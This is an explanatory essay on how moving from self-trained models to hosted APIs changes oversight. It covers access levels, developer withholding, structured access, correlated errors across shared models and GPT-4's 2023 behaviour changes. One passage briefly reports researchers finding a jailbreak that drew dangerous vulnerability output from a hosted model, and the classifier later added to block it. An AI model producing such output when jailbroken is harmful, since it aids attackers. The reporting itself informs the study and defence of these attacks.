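# From training models in-house to calling them through an API: what the change means for oversight

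## What a practitioner who trains a model holds, and what an API customer receives

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. A programmer chooses the general form of the calculation, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, until the outputs fit the examples well enough. The weights determine what the model does, and anyone with a copy of them can run, study and alter the model.

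For a long time, the organisation that used a model had usually also made it. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes early machine learning as work in silos, in which one organisation, often one researcher, collected the data and chose, trained and tested the model, with few exceptions outsourcing none of this. In 2026, an organisation that wants to sort documents or answer customers' questions usually sends a request over the internet to a large model that another company trained and runs, and gets text back through a software interface called an application programming interface (API). An API customer can do a great deal with little effort, but it holds much less than an organisation that trained its own model, and it mostly lacks the things an auditor or a regulator would ask for.

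For example, a firm might receive more job applications than its recruiters can read and want a model to pick out the ones they should read.

### Training a model in-house

Suppose the firm starts with an archive of 20,000 past applications, each with a note of whether recruiters invited the applicant to an interview. Staff gather the files, remove duplicates and unreadable scans, and label each remaining application "invited" or "not invited". They choose the model's features, such as years of experience, qualifications or counts of particular words. Then they train the model and test it. *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (2023) describes much the same sequence, adapted from Microsoft's description of the work.

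The test depends on a simple precaution. Before training, the staff set aside some applications, say 2,000, and keep them away from the training procedure. A model can score well on examples from its training data by memorising them, so only the held-out ones show whether it can generalise. If recruiters had invited 400 of those 2,000 applicants and the model rejects 60 of the 400, its miss rate is 60/400, or 15%. The firm can go on to compute the rate separately for men and women, or for people with foreign degrees, because it has the files and can sort them as it likes. (The labels record what recruiters did, not who would have been good at the job. A low error rate may only mean that the model copies the recruiters faithfully, prejudices included.)

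In practice, evaluation involves more than a single held-out set. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022). The engineers kept models running at companies in banking, retail, autonomous vehicles and other fields. Their teams maintained several test sets, updated them over time and made sure they had enough examples from the subgroups they cared about. Many of the companies first released a new model to a small share of live traffic, such as 1%, and one engineer said that all the stages of a release could take several months. After release, the engineers monitored live performance, added failures from real use to the test sets and retrained on fresh data. They also stored old versions so they could switch back when a new model performed badly.

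After training, the firm holds the training data, the weights, a record of how it trained the model and the error rates it measured. It also decides when anything changes. The firm may not keep this material in good order, but it has it in-house. The engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed complained of "tribal knowledge", things about a system that some colleague knew but nobody had written down.

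### Fine-tuning a downloaded model

Training from scratch suits a small model with a narrow task. Free text is harder, because the model must learn both English and which applicants recruiters preferred from the same 20,000 files. A pre-trained model has already learned English, because somebody trained it on broad data.

The standard example is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) at Google trained on about 3.3 billion words, 800 million from a collection of books and 2.5 billion from English Wikipedia. Nobody had to label this text. Language models take in and produce text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and BERT's vocabulary had 30,000 of them. The training procedure picked 15% of the tokens in the text at random, hid most of those, and adjusted the network's weights so that it got better at predicting the picked tokens from the words on both sides.

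The team put the code and the trained weights online. A model whose weights anyone may download is now called an open-weight model. The screening firm could download a copy and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case the labelled applications. The smaller version of BERT represents each text as 768 numbers, so a choice between two outcomes needs an output layer of 2 × 768 = 1,536 new weights, added to the roughly 110 million in the download. Fine-tuning then adjusts all the weights, including the downloaded ones. Starting from the pre-trained model, Devlin and colleagues could reproduce any result in their paper in at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors, or in a few hours on an ordinary graphics card. Fine-tuning could also work well with few labelled examples. On a test of logical inference with only 2,500 training examples,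 the larger version of BERT scored 70.1%, against 56.0% for an earlier OpenAI model.

After fine-tuning, the firm still has the weights, its own labelled files, its own error rates and control over versions. It did not assemble the pre-training text and has to accept Google's account of it, though Google does name the sources. It also inherits whatever the first round of training put into the model. Hopkins and colleagues found that an organisation fine-tuning someone else's model can undo a fairness constraint the original maker built in, but that doing so makes its own requirements harder to meet.

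### Calling a hosted model

Companies had begun selling predictions over the network well before BERT. Google introduced its Prediction API to selected developers in 2010 and opened it to everyone a year later. *Build smarter apps with the improved Google Prediction API* (Green, 2011) describes Ford researchers working on using it to predict a driver's destination so that a plug-in hybrid could save energy. Customers of such services uploaded their own examples, the provider trained a model on them, and the customers then sent in new cases for prediction. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) compared five of these services. BigML and PredictionIO let users download the finished model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft only answered queries, so by 2016 a firm could own all the data used to train a model without being able to inspect it. Google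 also did not disclose which training algorithm it used.

In December 2015, Google announced the Cloud Vision API (Google, 2015), whose customers no longer supplied training data either. They sent a picture and got back labels such as "boat" or "Eiffel Tower" from a model that Google had already trained. Each of these services did only one kind of job, so an image labeller could not be used to read applications.

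A large language model removes that limitation because the customer sets the task in the request itself. OpenAI began selling access to one in 2020. The text the customer sends is called the prompt. The screening firm's prompt might contain the job description, an instruction to answer "interview" or "reject", and one application. A paragraph of instructions replaces the 20,000 labelled files used before, and the firm does no training, so the model's weights don't change.

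This arrangement involves more parties than the in-house one:

- The developer is the company that trains the model.
- The host is the company that runs the model and answers requests. It is often the developer, but not always: OpenAI's *Changelog* records that its models became available through Amazon's Bedrock service in June 2026, and AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives the addresses at which Amazon's customers can call one of them.
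- The customer is the organisation or person that calls the API, here the screening firm.
- The end user is the person who works with the product that the customer has built, here a recruiter.

Job applicants have no account with the host and no contract with the developer, and they may not know that a model processed their file.

Cost helps explain why customers accepted the trade. In *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane predicted in 2022 that a growing share of AI work would rest on large pre-trained models that outsiders could reach only through APIs, and their reasons were mostly financial. They cited an estimate of $9 million to $17 million for training PaLM, then Google's newest language model, whereas using such a model through an API costs very little and takes far less engineering skill than running it. Developers can also charge for each use and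 block misuse as long as they keep the weights to themselves. API use was still inexpensive in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for a model released that September. At those prices, a decision on an application costs three cents if the application and instructions total 1,500 tokens and the model generates 300.

Practitioners can still download some models. In *The ARRT of Language-Models-as-a-Service*, La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues (2023) noted that LLaMA-7B, an open-weight model with about seven billion weights, would run on a single graphics card with 28 gigabytes of memory. They added that no downloadable model at the time matched the best hosted ones.

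### What comes back, and under what name

A language model produces its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then selects one, usually with some randomness, so the same prompt can yield different answers. The log-probability of a token is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the model gives "interview" a probability of 0.55 and "reject" 0.45, the natural logarithms are about −0.60 and −0.80. A customer who receives these numbers can see that the decision was close, but one who receives only the word "interview" cannot. Some hosted models return log-probabilities, but others, including GPT-6 Astra, do not.

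The customer picks a model by name. A snapshot name denotes one fixed version, while the host may point an alias at a new version. Anthropic states that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, and that any revised model gets a new one. Google offers auto-updated aliases for its Gemini models that switch to the newest stable version as soon as it is available. If the screening firm calls an alias, its screening model can change without the firm doing anything. A snapshot prevents this for as long as the host keeps it running. On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline.

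Some hosts also sell fine-tuning. The customer uploads examples, and the host trains an adapted version of the model and keeps it on its own machines, so the customer influences the weights but does not receive them. OpenAI is phasing out this option. GPT-6 Astra does not support it, and from 6 January 2027 even active fine-tuning customers will not be able to start new jobs.

### Four kinds of access

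Software security testers have long classified access by how much the tester can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applies this scheme to AI systems and adds a category for information about how a system was developed.

- Black-box access is the ability to choose inputs and see outputs, and nothing else. The screening firm has this when it sends an application and gets one word back.
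- Grey-box access adds some internal information. Token probabilities are the common case, and there are many shades, depending on how much the host reveals.
- White-box access is full access to the weights and the internal computations, including the ability to fine-tune. Anyone who downloads BERT has it.
- Outside-the-box access is access to information about how the developer built and deployed the model: training data, code, documents, the results of internal tests.

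The last kind is independent of the other three. Someone can download a model's weights and know nothing about the data behind them, and an inspector could read every internal document without being able to run the model. A separate dispute began in 2024 over which kinds an audit needs. For the screening firm, the categories are mainly useful for describing what it has under each arrangement.

| Who can… | The firm trains its own model | The firm fine-tunes BERT | The firm calls a hosted model |
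|---|---|---|---|
| see the training data? | The firm | The firm sees its own examples and knows the sources of the rest | The developer |
| inspect the weights? | The firm | The firm | The developer, and the host that runs the model |
| measure error rates? | The firm | The firm | The firm, if it has labelled applications to test with |
| freeze the version? | The firm, for as long as it likes | The firm, for as long as it likes | The host; the firm can ask for a snapshot until the host retires it |
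| explain a decision? | The firm, easily if the model is simple | The firm, with effort and imperfectly | The firm can only vary the input and compare outputs |
| read the applicants' data? | The firm | The firm | The firm and, within the limits of its terms, the host |

The API customer loses less information about error rates than about anything else. The firm can still run its 2,000 held-out applications through the API, for about $60 at three cents each, and calculate the same miss rate for the same subgroups. But the API was attractive partly because nobody had to label an archive, and a firm that skipped that step has no labels to check the model's outputs against.

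Explanations are harder to obtain. A common method makes many small changes to an application, records how the score moves, and fits a linear formula to the results. The largest coefficients show which features mattered for that applicant. Hopkins and colleagues use a hiring tool to show what goes wrong when several companies' models contribute to the score. They write the tool as h(x, f₁(x), …, fₙ(x)), where x is the application and each f is a supplier's model, such as one that extracts text from a scanned CV. The firm can explain h, its own part, but relies on each supplier to explain its f. It combines the explanations with the chain rule, multiplying the effect of x on f by the effect of f on the final score. Each explanation is an estimate with some error. For suppliers in a straight line, Hopkins and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected error that grows exponentially with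 the length of the line. In their simulations, applicants who followed the combined explanation had to change more to reverse the decision than those who followed an explanation of the whole system.

Those simulations used small networks and artificial data, and a firm that calls one hosted model is not at the end of a long line of suppliers. It can send the altered applications straight to the API. But one explanation can take a thousand queries, so explaining a three-cent decision about one applicant can cost $30. If the API returns only a word and no probability, most of the small changes will also leave the output the same. Asking the model for its reasons costs almost nothing, but that request is another prompt, as La Malfa and colleagues point out, so the model returns more generated text, not a record of its computation.

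In the first two arrangements, the applicants' files never have to leave the firm. OpenAI does not train on data sent to its API unless the customer opts in, but by default it keeps logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days to watch for abuse. Customers can apply for an option under which OpenAI keeps nothing after processing a request, so its staff cannot review the content, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). However, OpenAI may withdraw this option for particular models and customers to investigate severe risks, and it still keeps uploaded images that its scanner flags as possible child abuse material so that a person can check them. An applicant's privacy therefore depends partly on which settings the screening firm requested and whether OpenAI approved them.

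### Two kinds of opacity

Anderljung and colleagues worried that large models could become "doubly opaque" to society because a model's workings may be obscure and, separately, its developer may not reveal what it knows about them.

A large neural network is hard to interpret even for someone who holds every weight. The firm that fine-tuned BERT can print out all 110 million weights and still not know why one application scored lower than another, because no single weight represents "experience" or "has a degree". If its earlier model was a weighted sum of twenty features, anyone could read off how much a year of experience counted. The firm lost that legibility when it moved to a large network, and would have lost it even if models were never sold through APIs.

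The developer of a hosted model has the weights, the training data and its own test results, and it chooses what to share. This withholding is separate from the opacity that exists because researchers don't fully understand how neural networks work. La Malfa and colleagues draw the same line when they separate the problems that arise only with hosted models from those that all language models share. A contract, a law or a change of company policy could end the withholding at any time, but understanding the networks will take more research, and nobody knows how long that will take. Most methods for studying the inside of a network need the weights, so a developer that withholds them also keeps outside researchers from working on the interpretation problem where it matters most.

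Only the withholding comes from the move to APIs, and it is not new for everyone. An applicant rejected by an in-house model in 2015 could not inspect that model either. But the firm that made the decision could, and a court or regulator could demand the weights, training files or test results from it. A firm that calls a hosted model can hand over its prompts, any answers it stored and its contract with the host.

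## GPT-3 is sold as a hosted service, 2020 to 2022

In June 2020 OpenAI opened an API to a family of language models called GPT-3. The largest had 175 billion weights, roughly 1,600 times as many as the smaller version of BERT. Google had put BERT online for anyone to download. OpenAI had eventually done the same with its previous model, GPT-2, after first sharing only smaller versions that it thought less open to abuse. With GPT-3, it kept the weights private and charged for access.

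OpenAI (2020) presented the API as a general "text in, text out" interface that customers could try on almost any task in English. By September 2020, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for access and had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020).

### Why OpenAI kept the weights, and what it asked of customers

OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access instead of releasing the models. Revenue would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations besides big companies could have used the weights, so a hosted version would reach smaller ones. OpenAI could also respond to misuse by restricting or withdrawing access, which it could not do once people had downloaded the weights.

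Most customers would have chosen the hosted version anyway because the models were so large. But some organisations could have run the models themselves, so size doesn't explain why OpenAI withheld the weights from them. That decision rests on revenue and concerns about misuse. Both favour keeping the weights, so an outsider cannot tell how much each one counted. OpenAI offered no evidence about misuse, but wrote that an API "feels inherently safer" when nobody can predict what people will build.

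At first, OpenAI admitted only approved customers with approved uses, and every application had to pass a production review before it went live. Reviewers asked whether OpenAI supported the use, how risky it was, who the end users were and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. They also asked how open-ended the application was, because a product that lets anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt is easy to abuse. A customer could improve its chances of approval by keeping a person in the loop, limiting the length of outputs, filtering them or restricting the topics. OpenAI would cut off customers for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign), or for building products with too few safeguards.

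The screening firm would have had to describe its tool to OpenAI and wait for approval, but it had no comparable way to review GPT-3. OpenAI acknowledged that its models were biased, published some documentation, and opened a programme for academics to study the models. It reported tens of thousands of applicants to the programme but started with very few, so researchers who wanted to examine the model also had to wait for OpenAI's permission.

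### A few examples in place of a training run

OpenAI told customers that they could "program" the model by showing it a few examples of what they wanted, which researchers call few-shot prompting. This works because GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives. If the text consists of several job applications, each followed by "interview" or "reject", and ends with a new application, the most likely continuation is one of those two words. The examples influence only that one answer, so the customer has to send them again with the next request.

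*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the example of a chatbot that answers only questions about mathematics. The customer's software keeps a template with three sample questions and answers. Two ask for the names of the long side of a triangle (the hypotenuse) and a whole number (an integer). The third asks who the Democratic candidate was in the 1996 US presidential election, and the answer is an apology explaining that the chatbot only handles mathematics. The software adds the user's question to the end of the template, sends the whole text to GPT-3 and shows the user the continuation.

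A few years earlier, a customer who wanted such a chatbot would have needed a collection of labelled questions and a training run. With GPT-3, the customer needed three examples and could test a different template within minutes. But the template was not guaranteed to work. Shevlane describes only a hope that the model will generalise from the examples, and OpenAI warned that success varied with the complexity of the task. For harder tasks, OpenAI also let customers train the model on their own datasets.

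The template was also useful to OpenAI. Because prompts passed through OpenAI's computers, the company could in principle notice when a customer had promised a mathematics tutor but was running a general text generator.

### Shevlane's case for structured access

Shevlane called this arrangement structured access, meaning a controlled interaction in which users can apply a model's abilities but cannot copy or alter the model. The argument starts from the fact that a model is both information and a tool. Its weights are a file that people can inspect and pass on, and with the right computer they can run that file to write essays or sort social media posts. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file.

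Developers who worried about misuse had usually tried to publish some information and hold back the rest. Shevlane thinks this suits facts, such as medical records, but fails for know-how, because no amount of disclosure enables only the good uses. For example, researchers at Microsoft released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it without restriction. A developer also cannot take information back if a use turns out badly, or stop the first recipients from sharing it.

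A host has better options, because it can vet users, set rules for each kind of use, read the traffic and change the rules later. Shevlane gives the example of a developer that doesn't want its language model used for medical diagnosis. Removing medicine from the training data would damage the model for everyone, but the developer could instead refuse customers who want to diagnose patients. To stop users from getting around such restrictions, the developer has to keep the weights to itself, since anyone who has them can fine-tune a safety feature away. It also has to limit the number of queries, because a customer with enough outputs can train an imitation on them, a practice called distillation. Shevlane considered ways of locking a model that runs on the user's own hardware, such as encrypting the weights, and judged that they would be difficult to make work.

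One objection is that this arrangement concentrates power in the developer, which also profits from selling access. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, and could require developers to let outside researchers run tests on a model's internals. For instance, a researcher might upload an analysis program, and the developer would run it and send back the results. The chapter also questions whether open release spreads power, because it gives each person the freedom to use a model but no say over how others use it. Well-resourced organisations may gain the most, as when a company monitors its employees with surveillance software that they cannot use on their boss.

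The reply about outside rules depends on institutions that mostly did not exist in 2022, and until they do, the developer decides. The point about surveillance shows that open release may spread power unevenly, but it doesn't show that hosted access spreads power more evenly. Open release also lets outsiders study a model without asking its developer, an ability that Shevlane's proposals would only partly restore.

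### A prediction about research, and how it turned out

Shevlane also had a hand in the 2022 prediction that AI work would increasingly run through APIs. Anderljung and colleagues applied it to academic research and named five factors behind it:

- Training a leading model costs more than most researchers can pay. They cited an estimate of about $4.6 million for GPT-3, and the computing power behind leading models was doubling roughly every six months.
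- Studying a finished model costs very little.
- Developers have commercial and safety reasons to refuse downloads.
- An API spares researchers the engineering needed to run a large model.
- Academics may turn towards scrutinising large models, which is valuable work and suits them better than competing to build one.

Their example of a cheap study was a paper on anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3. They assumed it used at most 10,000 prompts of about 20 tokens each and as many answers of the same length, or 400,000 tokens. That would cost $24 at $0.06 per 1,000 tokens, and they allowed for error by saying "less than $100". Even at $100 each, 46,000 such studies would have cost only as much as one GPT-3 training run.

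Costs changed as expected. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, and its experiments cost about $270 in API fees.

Research through APIs was a novelty in 2020 but became common within a few years. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) provides the best count of the models researchers use. It covers all 74,029 papers published between 2018 and June 2026 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. A language model extracted the models used in each paper, and about 95% of the 425 extracted models checked by hand were correct. Of the papers published since 2023, 47.8% used at least one closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps) from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and 95% of those papers used an OpenAI model.

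Anderljung and colleagues expected companies to become increasingly hesitant to let others copy their models, but this has held only for the strongest models. Of the papers since 2023, 53.6% used an open-weight model, slightly more than used a closed one, and many used both. Meta's models appeared in 15,126 papers and Alibaba's in 8,788.

The open-weight models in these papers have a median size of 8 billion weights, small enough for a researcher to run on a single graphics card. Researchers can therefore inspect the inside of small models and fine-tune them, but they mostly study the largest ones from outside. It is harder to judge whether academics have turned towards scrutinizing models, because Dong and colleagues did not separate papers that examine a model from papers that use one to label data. They also covered only one field, the one closest to the technology.

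### What the developer sees and what the customer sees

When customers call a hosted model, the developer can read their prompts and the outputs, as far as its privacy terms allow. Unofficial resellers weaken this monitoring because the developer sees the reseller's account, not the person using it. The developer can also refuse particular requests, close accounts, withdraw the model, or change it for everyone on the same day. Customers have no comparable access to the training data, the internal tests, or the filters applied to their requests.

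Developers use these powers to decide which subjects a model may help with. In 2025, Anthropic introduced protections that restrict requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI has similar ones. Dong and colleagues explain that smaller models usually enforce such rules by classifying each request as it arrives, and these classifiers sometimes block legitimate requests and sometimes allow prohibited ones. A chemist whose legitimate question is refused cannot inspect the classifier or find out how often it errs, and Dong and colleagues argue that researchers in this position have no adequate substitute.

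In June 2026, a dispute over two new Anthropic models involved most of these powers at once. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to all users and a more capable model, Mythos 5, to selected partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company was keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to bypass its safeguards. Anthropic admitted that this policy had hurt it somewhat with customers.

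At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own staff. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. American Companies, a news outlet, traces the order to Amazon researchers who found a way to get dangerous output about software vulnerabilities from Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

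The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days after the order (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of tested attempts, according to American Companies. It had also arranged for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8 (RANE, 2026).

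This is roughly the control that OpenAI had argued for in 2020, except that the government forced its use over Anthropic's objections. Anthropic could withdraw the model everywhere and return it with a repair that covered every customer, but neither step would have affected copies on other people's computers. Customers had no part in these decisions. Hundreds of millions of people had been using the model when it disappeared in one evening over a security concern that the government had not explained in detail even to Anthropic. When the model returned, it handled some tasks differently.

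The developer lacks some information too. OpenAI or Anthropic may be able to read the applications the screening firm sends and recognise that someone is using the model to choose whom to interview. But the developer does not learn whether the model rejected good applicants, because the interviews and later performance reviews stay with the firm. A developer can therefore spot spam far more easily than a biased hiring tool. To judge the hiring tool, somebody would have to combine the firm's data on outcomes with the developer's knowledge of the model, and the API does not do this.

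### When many products share a model

A developer that hosts one model for all its customers can repair it for all of them at once, but the model's faults also spread to all of them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that widespread reliance on a few models creates single points of failure, since a flaw in one model can reach every application built on it, in health care and banking alike. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three model providers accounted for 44% of all the model providers that firms named, and the top three cloud providers for 73% of the cloud providers. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) points out that a single bank cannot see this shared dependency from its own position or fix it with its own controls. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee has identified it as a possible risk to the whole financial system.

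An outage is the simplest shared fault, and customers can prepare for one by arranging a second supplier. In June 2026 a customer of Fable 5 could switch to another company's model, or to one of Anthropic's other models, which the order did not affect. Shared mistakes are harder to deal with because they cause no visible failure.

Suppose twenty employers each interview the top quarter of the same pool of applicants. If each ranked people at random, an applicant's chance of rejection by all twenty would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. If all twenty use the same model and the same job description, they produce the same ranking, and 75% of applicants get no interview. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of simulation with 60 real CVs and 20 language models. When each employer picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants still got no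 interview.

These numbers alone don't show harm, because twenty employers with perfect judgement would also agree and turn away the same 75%. A high rate of rejection everywhere is harmful only to the extent that the shared ranking is wrong. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that a shared algorithm raises the risk of exclusion at all, although Raghavan helped start the debate with a 2021 paper on the dangers of shared algorithms.

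Kim and colleagues also found benefits when they let the simulated market run until employers had filled their vacancies. With a single shared model, the applicants who got jobs ended up with employers they liked better, because the same people received several offers and could choose. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job under the shared model, but multiplied it by seven when employers chose at random, so the shared model put people with less time to apply at less of a disadvantage. The drawback for employers was that, among the arrangements that used language models, the single shared model was the worst at matching the best-rated applicants to jobs.

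### Whether a second model helps

A customer worried about a model's mistakes might have another company's model check its answers. This helps more when the two models fail on different questions.

Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so models may share more of their errors as they improve.

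The comparison with random picking probably overstates the effect, since question writers try to make some wrong answers tempting. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that any judgment that models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expects and on which models and questions are sampled.

Chen's central measure avoids part of the difficulty by counting the questions that every model gets wrong. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. A system that chooses among the models' answers, by voting or by sending each question to the most suitable model, therefore cannot score above 94.8% on that set. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2% of such joint failures, so checking models two at a time makes a large pool look safer than it is. With only 17 shared failures,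 Chen's 95% interval for the rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the overlap between models' errors as a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. Kohli used the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges. With φ = 0.391, the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Using the whole panel instead of its best single member raised accuracy only from 71.8% to 72.0%.

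Picking a checker from a different company lowers the correlation, but the gain may be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the joint rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

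If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims, they both accept 9.8% of them at a correlation of 0.36 and 8.2% at a correlation of 0.26. Halving each checker's error rate to 10% at the higher correlation would lower the joint rate to 4.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured those two average correlations, one for pairs of models from the same family and one for pairs from different families. They tested 15 open-weight models, using a simple classifier called a probe to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Joint acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% when the models came from different families. With another type of probe, it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A customer choosing a checker should therefore care more about its accuracy than about who made it. The screening firm could measure that accuracy on its labelled applications, if it still has any.

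### How far the shift had gone by late 2026

Businesses are harder to count than research papers. About 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, reported by the Cyprus Mail (2025). The total does not separate firms that call a hosted model from those that download one or train their own. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024) has a partial breakdown for 2021, when 53% of the firms using AI had bought ready-made commercial software. Buying AI software was already common before ChatGPT appeared, though "ready-made" covers much more than hosted language models.

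In the Bank of England's survey of financial firms, outside companies had supplied a third of all AI uses in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. The firms had implemented the rest themselves. Large general-purpose models accounted for only 17% of uses, so most AI in British finance was still the older kind that does one narrow job. The hosted share has probably grown since, but these figures don't suggest that hosted models had replaced in-house ones by 2024.

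The same mixture appears in research. Dong and colleagues counted BERT and its contemporaries as a separate category, which was still the most used in 14 of the 20 countries and regions that publish the most. Researchers typically fine-tune such models themselves. In the United States, older models, open-weight language models and closed ones each appeared in about 56% of papers. Papers from China leaned towards open-weight models, which 68% of them used, while France had the lowest use of closed models of the 20, at 25%.

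An open-weight model is the main alternative for a customer that dislikes depending on a host. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy, alter it remotely or block it in one country, and the customer can test and fine-tune it without permission. The best open-weight models were some months behind the best hosted ones in late 2026, but that gap matters little for sorting job applications. Hardware is often the larger obstacle. Dong and colleagues found that use of models with more than 70 billion weights was still concentrated in relatively few institutions, more so than use of closed models. Open-weight models also remain partly opaque, since many developers publish the weights but not the training data. If someone discovers a dangerous flaw in one, its developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

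Some developers, by contrast, now restrict access more tightly than OpenAI did in 2020. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) notes that Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to partners in a programme called Glasswing. When the government relaxed its order, Mythos 5 returned to a limited group of American organisations, while Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide. The leading developers also have stronger models that only their own staff can use, so outsiders cannot study them even by sending prompts and reading the replies, as ordinary customers can with Fable 5.

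## Hosted models change or disappear while customers rely on them, from 2023

By the summer of 2023, many regular users of GPT-4 believed that it was getting worse. OpenAI denied a popular rumour that it had lowered the model's quality to save on computing. An organisation that trains its own model could settle such a question by running the old weights beside the new ones. GPT-4's users didn't have the weights, but OpenAI's API offered snapshots of the model from March and June, so outsiders could at least send both the same questions.

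### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. In their best-known test, they asked each model whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told it to think step by step. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the questions correctly in March and 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5 improved from 7.4% to 86.8%. The average length of GPT-4's answers fell from 821 characters to fewer than four, because the June version skipped the steps and usually just answered "No". Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* opened with these figures.

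However, all 500 numbers were prime, so a program that always printed "yes" would have scored 100%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes, with no factor below 30. The March version labeled nearly all of them prime, and the June version labeled nearly all of them composite. Neither version was doing the arithmetic; in one transcript, the March version listed every prime up to 139 and stated that none of them divided the number, without doing any division.

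Chen and colleagues then revised their paper, adding 500 composite numbers to the test. GPT-4's accuracy on the combined set fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, a drop of 33 points, compared with 95 in the paper's first version. Giving the same answer every time would score 50% on this set, so the June model did about as well as guessing. The March model did better than Narayanan and Kapoor's test would suggest, probably because the revised paper used easier composites. If it still recognised 97.6% of the primes, it got about 70% of the composites right.

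### A change in behaviour is not a loss of capability

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection was about what the results meant. They distinguished what a model can do from what it does in response to a particular prompt. A model acquires its capabilities in the first, broad round of training, which takes months for the largest models and is not repeated. Fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and can bring out or suppress a capability. They therefore expected capabilities to stay much the same from March to June while behaviour shifted, and they found nothing in the paper to contradict this.

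The coding test fits their account well. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy programming problems, asked for code only, and sent the unedited answers to an automatic judge. The share of GPT-4's answers that passed fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the judge could not run code with those marks. For the revised paper, they removed everything that was not code, and the June version then passed 70% of the problems while the March version still passed 52%. GPT-4 had become better at programming but worse at following the instruction to return only code.

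The results on step-by-step reasoning are harder to interpret. In another test, GPT-4 had to count the "happy numbers" (defined by a rule about their digits) in a range. Asking it to reason in steps raised its accuracy by 56.6 percentage points in March but only 3.2 in June. A different prompt might have brought the reasoning back. A customer with black-box access would have to find such a prompt to show that the capability survives, and failing to find one would not prove that it is gone.

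Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that such changes can break products, because software built on an API depends on the model's behaviour. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer yes or no inside square brackets, it complied 99.5% of the time in March but only 0.5% in June, because it kept capitalising the first letter. If the screening firm's software looks for the exact word "interview", it could miss every successful applicant when the model writes "Interview" instead.

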